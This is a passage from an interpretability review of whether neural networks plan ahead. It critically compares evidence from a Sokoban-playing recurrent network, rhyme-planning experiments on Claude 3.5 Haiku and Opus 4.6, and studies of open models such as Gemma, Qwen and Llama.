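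On harder puzzles, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that a probe for box movements could identify at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. For each square, the probe predicts which direction the next box to leave will go, whether that happens in three steps or in fifty, so the result doesn't mean that the network keeps an ordered list of its next 50 actions. The network does have some information about timing, because Taufeeque and colleagues found separate channels for short-term and long-term moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

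### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether these arrows affect the agent's behavior by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. When they edited the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

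Many of the edited squares lay ahead of the agent or the box, so this is quite direct evidence of lookahead. The evidence is imperfect because the edit at the start of the long route affects an almost immediate move, and the levels were simple and handmade.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used harder, standard levels. Rewriting a box's direction at its current square produced the desired push 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't get the box obviously stuck. These edits mostly concern the next push, so they provide less evidence about distant moves. But after the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it instead, which suggests it keeps checking its plan against the board.

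### What extra time changes

Letting the Sokoban network run several times on the first board before it moves helps most on levels with long solutions. On the levels it solved only with six extra runs, the network without them put the first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra runs therefore seem to help by preventing a push that makes immediate progress but ruins the puzzle later.

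The agent sometimes gets this time without help, by walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box. Each step costs points, so this looks like a mistake, but several results suggest that it is useful:

- Most of the circles begin in the first five steps, when the plan is least complete.
- The plan improves about 60% faster during a circle than at comparable times outside one.
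- Six extra runs at the start remove about 75% of the early circles.

Bush and colleagues found a similar connection during training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read future moves well. This is a correlation, but a network that only reacted in fixed ways to the present board would gain little from seeing the same board again.

### Building paths from both ends

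Taufeeque and colleagues were able to explain how the network builds its plan, without relying on probes. Individual channels in its memory represent pushes in one direction. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, a box that reaches this square will go right. The network extends these paths with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. Leaving out turns and some details of the memory, we can write the update for a "right" channel $r$ as

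$$r_{\text{new}}(x)=r(x)+\alpha\,r(x-1)+\beta\,r(x+1)-b(x)$$

where $x$ is the column. The $\alpha$ term extends a path forward, because a box pushed right from column $x-1$ arrives at $x$ and may need another push. The $\beta$ term extends a path backward, because a push from $x+1$ requires the box to get there first. The last term, $b(x)$, stops the path at walls and other obstacles.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty corridor and its target is in column 5. In an idealised version, the plan would grow like this:

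| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the board | → | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | → | → | |

Other kernels extend a path around corners, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another route can form. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained separately. They also made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, which let an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

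The Sokoban network's kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a push will move a box. Othello-GPT represents the state of its game, but nobody has shown that it uses the rules to work out a later state. The Sokoban network does something like this every time it extends a path.

### Does it compare plans?

Bush and colleagues say that the agent's method resembles a search from both ends that develops several paths in parallel. In their examples, it first forms an obvious route and then replaces it with a longer one that works. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concludes, with low confidence, that its network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, predicting how good each outcome is and choosing the best. The researchers couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the time the network needed didn't track how many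 positions a standard search program had to examine.

In the later work on path channels, the network was given a level with two equally good routes, and both were active at first. Channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so the slightly more active route soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed these inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents alternatives and selects one, but it doesn't appear to score each complete plan. It tends to take shorter routes because they connect the box to the target sooner.

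### Lookahead or constraint satisfaction?

When the network builds a path back from a target, it starts with a requirement given by the board and computes what would meet it. This is constraint satisfaction in the ordinary sense. Each push must leave the box where the next push begins, no push may go through a wall, and the kernels enforce these conditions one square at a time.

The Sokoban network represents particular future pushes, so working back from a target isn't *backward constraint satisfaction* as this report uses the term. Once a path connects a target to a box and affects the box's next move, the network is looking ahead, whichever end the path started from. Working back from the target is also a form of backward chaining, the method used by the transformer that finds paths through trees.

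A path that hasn't reached a box yet is harder to classify as representing the present board or a future one. In the corridor, the arrow in column 4 initially means only that a box pushed right from there would land on the target. This is a fact about the present board, much like BT4's feature for squares from which a rook could soon give check. The arrow becomes part of a plan when the path reaches a box. The timing of this affects the agent's choice, and Taufeeque and colleagues used it to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This is good evidence that the part of the path near the target helps decide the first push.

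## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before writing the line?

Lindsey and colleagues studied the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. The couplet provides the best-known evidence that a language model, like the Sokoban networks, represents something it hasn't yet produced.

### The route from "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line, and took the most likely token at each step. They then computed a circuit for the last word, "rabbit", tracing it back to the features that had contributed to it. An important group of these features was active at the line break, before the second line began. If Claude had chosen the rhyme only at the last moment, the features for sound and meaning should have come together at the end of the second line.

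The main route has three steps:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with an "eet", "it" or "et" sound.
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. The "rabbit" features then activate features at the end of the second line that make Claude output "rabbit".

A second circuit, for the word "like", started from the same "rabbit" features. These activated features for comparisons that end in a noun, which raised the probability of "like".

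Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and both words fit the rhyme, which suggests that the features represent possible endings. The "rabbit" features seem to be the ordinary ones that are active when Claude reads "rabbit", so they might have been active only because the first line mentions a carrot. That would not explain the "habit" features, because "habit" has no connection with carrots.

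### What the edits changed

To test the circuits, Lindsey and colleagues edited features at the line break in Claude itself. In one set of experiments, they fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and looked only at how Claude finished it. In another, they let Claude write the whole second line and sampled it 500 times per edit. The table gives the most common endings they reported.

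| Edit at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a new line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
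| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

Late retrieval of the rhyme can't easily explain why suppressing "rabbit" alone made it fall from 81% to 2%. At the last position, the model could still use "grab it" and "starving", and a starving rabbit makes far more sense than a starving habit. "Rabbit" and "habit" share a rhyme sound, so the ending must have depended on something more specific than the sound.

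Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one position at a time. Claude wrote "green" only when they made this edit at the line break. If the edit simply made "green" more likely wherever they applied it, it should have worked at some of the other positions too. The result suggests that Claude stores the planned word at the line break and that later positions retrieve it from there.

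The edits to the rhyme sound are more ambiguous evidence. Removing the "it" sound led Claude to end the line with animals that made sense but didn't rhyme, and replacing it with "ee" usually led to animals that rhymed with "ee". This fits the proposed route, in which the sound determines the candidate words. But the last position could also have retrieved the "ee" sound and combined it with the need for a hungry animal, without Claude having represented "chimpanzee" at the line break. That would be backward constraint satisfaction. Claude may well be able both to plan a rhyme ahead and to find one this way.

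The samples without any edit also show that "choose" is too strong a word for what happens at the line break. "Rabbit" ends the line when Claude takes the most likely token at every step, but it ended only 22% of the sampled lines. Another 34% ended in "habit", so Claude seems to hold candidates at the line break without settling on one. A further 34% ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a planned-word feature for these lines, which remained almost as common when they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit". Their evidence for particular planned words therefore covers a little over half of the lines Claude normally writes for this couplet.

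### Did the planned word shape the rest of the line?

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the planned word also affects the words before it. They kept only "His hunger was" from the second line and suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Claude continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

This is the study's most important result on lookahead, because the middle of the line changed to suit a different word while the rhyme sound stayed the same.

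Some of the sampled lines suggest that the "rabbit" features represent the line's ending rather than its topic. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude still wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it", so the edit had mainly stopped "rabbit" from coming last and hadn't removed rabbits from the topic. If the features did represent the topic, suppressing them might make a comparison with an animal less likely, and Claude could then have ended on "habit" because it was the best rhyme for the resulting line.

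The "green" experiments provide further evidence that Claude planned its rhyme. When the line was fixed as far as "starving", Claude had little room to prepare for "green", and the three most common endings with that word totaled 41%. When Claude could write the whole line, 73% of lines ended in "green", even though the researchers injected the feature at a third of the strength. Claude also wrote phrases that suited the word, such as "so youthful and green".

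When Claude wrote the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" lowered the share of lines ending in "habit" from 34% to 26% and raised the share ending in "it" by ten percentage points. With 500 samples per condition, the drop in "habit" is unlikely to be chance. So "a powerful habit" is good evidence that the planned word can affect the middle of a line, but Claude doesn't generally switch to "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed.

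Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the constraint in the context. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

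Like any steering experiment, this one doesn't show how often Claude comes up with such a word on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other half, or Claude may not always plan.

### How strong were the edits?

Setting a feature to zero is enough to remove it, but Lindsey and colleagues usually set suppressed features to minus ten times their normal value, which can't happen in an ordinary run because these features are never negative. Later positions may then have received a strong signal *against* "rabbit", which could have changed the line even if Claude normally makes little use of the "rabbit" features. They injected "green" at 5 to 15 times its maximum activation in an unedited run.

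The strongest edits seem to have disturbed more than the plan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", all six example lines they published began with a lower-case word starting with "de", such as "delighted", "debating" or "delicious". Losing two possible rhymes doesn't explain this pattern. The six examples may be unrepresentative, but they are a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages.

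Later work by Anthropic answers part of this objection. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activation at the line break with one representing a verse about a mouse. They kept the activation at its original length, so the intervention wasn't ten times too strong. Claude then consistently ended the line in "mouse", provided they made the replacement at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the ending even without an exaggerated intervention, although a whole activation carries much more information than a planned word.

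### What the replacement network leaves out

The circuits describe a replacement network, so their accuracy depends on how closely that network matches the original model, which it does imperfectly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest predictions.

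To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as an unexplained error, so that the replacement's output exactly matches Claude's. Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching the output doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way. When they made the same edit in a replacement and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers.

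The experiments on Claude itself are therefore much better evidence than the circuits. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured what the edits did, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They also put most weight on changes in Claude's output, because their editing procedure guarantees some of the effects on other features.

The method takes attention patterns as given, so the circuits can show that information about "rabbit" passes from the line break to the position that produces "like", but not why that position attends to the line break. This gap is important because a stored plan is useful only if later positions attend to it.

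### From one couplet to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues describe the forward and backward planning they found as basic, and their case studies as existence proofs drawn from a biased sample of successes. They think planning in poems is probably more widespread than their few examples show, but they explicitly don't claim this.

Public statements about the study went further. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Joshua Batson, one of the study's authors, said of planning, "This is probably happening all over the place." Anthropic's summary for general readers said simply that "Claude plans ahead". Batson's guess may be right, but evidence from rhyming couplets can't establish it, because the end of a line is a clear target with a known position and most prose has nothing comparable.

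Outside researchers can't check the result directly because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights. Ma and Rui, among others, have looked for similar planning in open models instead.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model, using a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times as a likely ending for the verse.

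On its own, this is weak evidence of a plan. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it might work out the rhyme from an activation that represents only a carrot and "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences beyond what an activation contains. Its descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a description for this couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the prompt.

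They therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two. They then added this difference to Claude's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of the push relative to the activation. At $\alpha=0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

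The experiment shows that the line break can influence the ending in Opus 4.6 too. But it is a less specific test than suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because changing the carrots to cheese also changes the topic. A line about a mouse could follow from the new topic even if the line break didn't represent a planned ending.

Replacing the whole activation at the line break worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku but had no effect in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The result would also make sense if Opus 4.6 worked out the ending only as it wrote the line, since later positions could still attend to "grab it" in the first line.

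## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Several groups have tried rhyming couplets on models whose weights are public, and their verdicts conflict.

| Study | Models | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering at the end of the first line, then regenerating the last word of the second | Planning is universal |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Circuits and steering with transcoder features | Forward planning, but little backward planning |
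| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Probes and activation patching | Only Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing features for later words | Improvisation |

The findings conflict partly because researchers defined planning differently, but more because they intervened in different parts of the network and measured different things afterwards.

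### Changing the word that the line has to rhyme with

For *What’s the plan?*, the researchers used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night" and words that rhyme with "sing". Each had 85 first lines for training and 20 for testing. To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its activations at the end of the training lines in each family and added the difference to the activation for a test line:

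$$h'=h+1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})$$

The researchers edited a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best. They then sampled 50 versions of the second line for each test line.

Editing the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one. The exceptions were models that rhyme poorly, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B.

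*What's the plan?* counts this as evidence of forward planning, on the grounds that an early edit couldn't predictably change a later word unless the early position represented the plan. But the result would be the same if the model retrieved the rhyme late. Suppose the first line ends in "wing", and the model looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line. If an edit makes "wing" resemble "night", the second line will end in something like "light", even though the model planned nothing. The edit also tended to work best in the lower layers, where it is similar to typing a different word into the prompt.

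Ma and Rui's patches at the rhyme word also show which word a model rhymes with, but not when it selects a rhyme. When they replaced the rhyme word's activations in every layer, the new rhyme appeared in 76% of samples from Qwen3-32B but only 1% from Qwen3-0.6B, most likely because the smallest model hardly rhymes at all.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects to the steering for a different reason. The difference between rhyme families is 4.0 long in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 produces pushes of very different sizes. I don't think this can be the main problem, since activations as a whole are on different scales in different models. Each model gets a push 1.5 times as long as its own average difference between two rhymes, which is somewhat further than a real change of rhyme would move the activations, but much less than the tenfold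 edits in the Claude experiments.

### Do the middle words lead to the rhyme?

The regeneration test, in which the model fills in the second line's last word without seeing the first line, is better evidence of lookahead because it tests the words before the rhyme. All 23 models picked the original rhyme more often than chance, measured as the average rate at which the model picks words from the other rhyme families. This measure doesn't account for topic. If the first line ends in "night", the second may well mention the moon or the stars, and such a line is more likely to end in "light" or "bright" than in "boat" or "ship", whether or not the model planned its ending. Shared topic could therefore account for part of the unsteered result.

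The steered version of the test is more convincing. The model writes its second line while a steering vector pushes it towards a new rhyme, and then regenerates the last word with the first line removed. The subject of the first line stays the same, so it has no particular connection with the new rhyme. Models still reached the new rhyme at rates close to those for ordinary lines. The steering vector might carry some topic of its own, since lines that end in "-ight" are probably about darkness or light more often than other lines. Even so, this is the best evidence from a wide range of models that the rhyme affects earlier words.

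Two examples from Gemma2 9B show how the wording changes:

| First line ends in | Normal second line | Steered second line |
|---|---|---|
| "a bird's wing" | "Soaring above where true joy will sing" | "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" |
| "sturdy, reddish brick" | "And stood for years, enduring every trick" | "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain" |

In the second example, "sun" doesn't rhyme with anything relevant, but it prepares for "rain". The model may have represented "rain" and chosen "sun" to go with it. Or it may have learned that "sun" is a good word when a line about surviving the years needs an "-ain" ending, without representing "rain". That would be backward constraint satisfaction. Steering between rhyme families can't rule this out, because it changes the required sound as well as any planned word.

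Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the middle words prepare for the rhyme and found that they mostly do not. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". They then changed the models' features at the end of the first line, setting those for the original rhyme sound to −3 times their normal strength and adding those for another sound at 7 times their normal strength. The two larger models they steered, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

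The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one with the steering still on. If the steered wording made the new rhyme more likely, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from both.

The two regeneration tests may have given opposite results because they leave the model with different information about the rhyme. In the Qwen-3 test, the first line stays in the prompt and the steering supplies the new sound, so the model needs little help from the middle words. In *What's the plan?*, the middle words are the only remaining source of information about the rhyme, so the test will detect even a slight leaning towards it in those words. A model whose wording leans weakly towards its rhyme could easily pass this second test and fail the Qwen-3 test.

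The Qwen-3 steering may also have been incomplete. Hanna and Ameisen identified rhyme features with a rule that they say misses a fair number of them, so part of the original rhyme may have survived the edit. The steering did change the middle of the line in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, where steered lines departed from the original wording sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling.

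When the researchers switched the steering off, the model produced the original rhyme from about 60% of the steered lines and nearly 100% of the original ones. This gap could mean that the original wording favoured the original rhyme, but the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed in the first place, which inflates the figure for the original lines. Together, these results are good evidence against strong backward planning in Qwen-3, but they don't rule out a weak form of it.

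### When does the rhyme start to matter?

The circuits for Qwen-3 suggest that the rhyme mostly doesn't affect how the model starts its second line. The model seems to retrieve the rhyming sound only when features that signal the end of the line is near become active.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the strength of those features. Making them five times as strong early in the second line made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two words too soon. Some lines rhymed several times over, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Setting the same features to −5 times their normal strength cut the rate of correct rhymes to below 20%, on couplets the models had previously rhymed every time. So these models do use late retrieval, an alternative to planning, to produce rhymes.

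Claude may not be the only language model that plans its rhymes. Researchers studying another model traced its circuits back from the rhyme word. A circuit for "laid" shows what produced "laid", but it can't show why the model first wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows". In Claude, the influence of "rabbit" on the earlier word "like" appeared in a circuit for "like".

A small minority of the Qwen-3 circuits contained features for a particular upcoming word. A feature for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified this feature in the opening of a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But such edits rarely worked this well. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the intended word and had wording that prepared for it. Hanna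 and Ameisen suggest that the model may use these features to plan short phrases, but they are rather uncertain about this.

Similarly, the two main rhyming heads in Gemma2 9B usually make a large difference only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, the researchers stopped steering and copied in only the steered outputs of these heads, which reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. Both studies therefore describe models in which the rhyme gains influence in the last few words of the line. *What’s the plan?* counts this as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen emphasise how little of the line it covers.

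Nainani and colleagues found no preparation when they gave the carrot couplet to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked every prediction from "A" to "tasty" for a feature that both favoured a later word and affected the words leading up to it, and found none. In the circuit for "habit", some features represented sounds such as "et" and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features for "habit" itself became important only at the last step.

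The line itself fits this account. "Crunchy" suits a carrot but is an odd word for a habit, as one would expect if the model chose "habit" only after writing "crunchy".

This is reasonable evidence of improvisation, but it comes from one couplet and one small model. The procedure could have missed a planned rhyme sound. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders trained only on MLP outputs from the base version of the model. Their circuit for "habit" contains about 26,000 features, which is a lot to interpret by hand.

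### What does the line break contribute?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the edits that changed the rhyme were made at the line break. *What's the plan?* reports that a similar edit has a pronounced effect in only two of the model sizes tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and that it works in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each.

Ma and Rui got a similar result by patching. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at a single position in every layer.

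| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and the signal was stronger in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, a probe at the line break beat one at the next position by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. But in Qwen and Llama, replacing this information hardly changed the rhyme, so the line break evidently contains information about the rhyme that later positions don't use.

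In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer worked best at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the lines. That figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates for individual pairs between 40% and 90%. The difference between the models is much less uncertain. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no noticeable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

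They also traced how the information reaches the line break:

1. They ran the normal prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced.
2. They saved what five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 then delivered to the line break.
3. They inserted those five outputs into an otherwise normal run.

This redirected 57% of the lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

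The result explains how the rhyme gets to the line break, but raises doubt about whether to call it a plan. Three of the five heads attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word, so they may just copy its sound. The line break would then represent a constraint from the first line ("it ended in '-ight'") rather than a plan for the next one ("it will end in 'light'"). Ma and Rui acknowledge a related gap, that the information at the line break might influence the text only when someone inserts it artificially.

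Two observations in *What's the plan?* suggest that the line break contributes more than a copy of the previous line's final sound. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, even though both lines end in "-ight". If the feature only recorded how the previous line ended, it should be active at both line breaks, but it is active at the one where the model still has a rhyme to produce. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

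The researchers also steered toward a particular word at the line break, either "night" or "light", which share a rhyme sound. This changed the probability of ending on the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The larger change suggests that the line break can influence the choice of word as well as the sound. But the steering vectors came from first lines written to suggest one word or the other, so they may have represented darkness or brightness instead of a planned ending. The researchers think models may need to be larger to plan specific words.

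Even Gemma3 27B doesn't need the line break to rhyme. It could still rhyme well when the researchers prevented later positions from attending to the line break, and it could also manage when they blocked attention to the rhyme word instead. Its rhyming largely failed only when they blocked both. The words it wrote in the middle of the line led to the rhyme most reliably when later positions could attend to both.

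The patching experiments measure only the final rhyme. In the examples that Ma and Rui give, the prompt also fixes the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so those words could not change to fit the rhyme. Steering at the line break does affect the middle of the line in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, by about as much as steering at the rhyme word. Of the results for open models in these studies, those for these two are therefore the closest to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

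### A replication at a different position

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, which first appeared in April 2026, Jacopin reported an independent replication of the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for a network committing to an answer early and never correcting it. In the paper's main example, the model has to supply the last word of a four-line verse whose third line ends in "about".

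Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "out" and injected a feature for "around", repeating the edit at each position. The probability of "around" stayed at about 0.00000005 for edits at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

The graph of these probabilities has a single sharp peak, like the one for Claude, but in a different place. In Claude, the edit worked at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked immediately before the rhyme word, where a feature that favours "around" can make "around" the next token. The Claude experiment was evidence of lookahead because of the peak's position, so the replication doesn't support the same conclusion.

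In a correction added in July, Jacopin acknowledges the difference and reports that the same edit has no effect on the rhyme when applied at the line break. The corrected paper still describes the final position as where the model commits to a rhyme. That is doubtful, because Jacopin later found that randomly chosen features also influence the next token most at that position. An edit can therefore have its greatest effect there even if the model chooses the rhyme elsewhere.

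In the September follow-up, Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt stopped at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. Injecting "around" there made it the *first* word in 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

This is weak evidence against planning, because the method selected features by the words they promote as output. Such features promote their words immediately, whereas a planned word must affect the output several tokens later, and the model may represent it with different features.

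A second experiment avoids this problem by using no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line. Replacing the line break's activations in every layer with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate as low as about 1.4%. Gemma 2 2B rhymed correctly in only 28% of these lines without an edit, but if it stored a plan at the line break, the replacement should still have produced the other poem's rhyme in far more than 11 lines.

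So Gemma 2 2B almost certainly doesn't store its rhyme at the line break in these poems. Jacopin describes the result as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it, which seems right. The result agrees with the lack of any effect in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B.

### Could the models work out the rhyme again at each word?

The negative results at the line break don't rule out a plan that the model recomputes at each word, since it can still read the rhyme word in the first line. There is some evidence that this happens for the last few words. Recomputing the plan would explain why the steered wording leads to the new rhyme even in models that don't use the line break, and the Qwen-3 feature for "night" before "in the night" is the kind of representation one would expect. Alternatively, the models may retrieve only the sound and rely on learned patterns about which phrases suit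 it.

Earlier in the line, the evidence suggests that the models don't represent the coming rhyme word. Ma and Rui also trained probes at positions after the line break, and these predicted the coming rhyme word much less accurately than probes at the line break or the rhyme word. If the models were recomputing the ending at every word, probes should be able to read it at those positions too. The probes may have missed it, because they had only 1,000 training examples and could read only information in a simple linear form. But no one has shown that Qwen or Llama represents the end of a line while writing its first words.

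"Universal" is too strong a description of the results in *What's the plan?*. All 23 models adjust some of their wording to the rhyme, but this doesn't establish that all 23 represent a future word, or that they choose one before starting the line.

### Why only some models use the line break

Model size may help explain why some models use the line break and others don't. Larger models generally rhyme better, and their line breaks contain more readable information about the rhyme. Within the Gemma-3 family, the line break has no effect at 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

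Differences in how the models divide text into tokens can't account for the results either. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends with a comma. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma treats them as two and so has a position for the line break alone. But the published examples in *What's the plan?* have no comma before the line break, and steering there still had a pronounced effect only in the two Gemma models. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B also divide text in the same way, so tokenization can't explain a difference between them.

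Instruction tuning improves rhyming, but the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B already respond to steering at the line break, so they must have learned to use the line break while training to predict ordinary text. Ma and Rui leave open whether something in Gemma's architecture or its training made the difference.

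## Do models prepare for a later word in ordinary grammar and code?

Rhyme is an awkward test of lookahead because the first line already contains the sound that the second line has to match. English articles are a cleaner test because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, which isn't in the text yet. A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The model has only two forms to choose between, and researchers know to look for the planned word at the position just before the article.

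Psychologists have used the articles "a" and "an" in a similar way to test whether readers predict how upcoming words sound. A 2005 study reported that readers' brain activity responds to an unexpected article before the noun appears. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* reports that nine laboratories, testing 334 people, reproduced the effect for nouns but not for articles. So even a human reader who expects "accountant" may not expect "an".

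*We found an neuron in GPT-2* was an early attempt to find out how a language model makes this choice. It used a short text in which the narrator picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree, ending just after the second "picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict "a", and patching a single neuron in layer 31 recovered half of the difference. That neuron just raises the score of "an", so it explains only the last step. The noun "apple" was also already in the prompt, so the model could have read it there. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes a route that needs no noun, in which attention heads recognise particular phrases and activate neurons that predict a specific next token.

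### Agreement in Qwen-3
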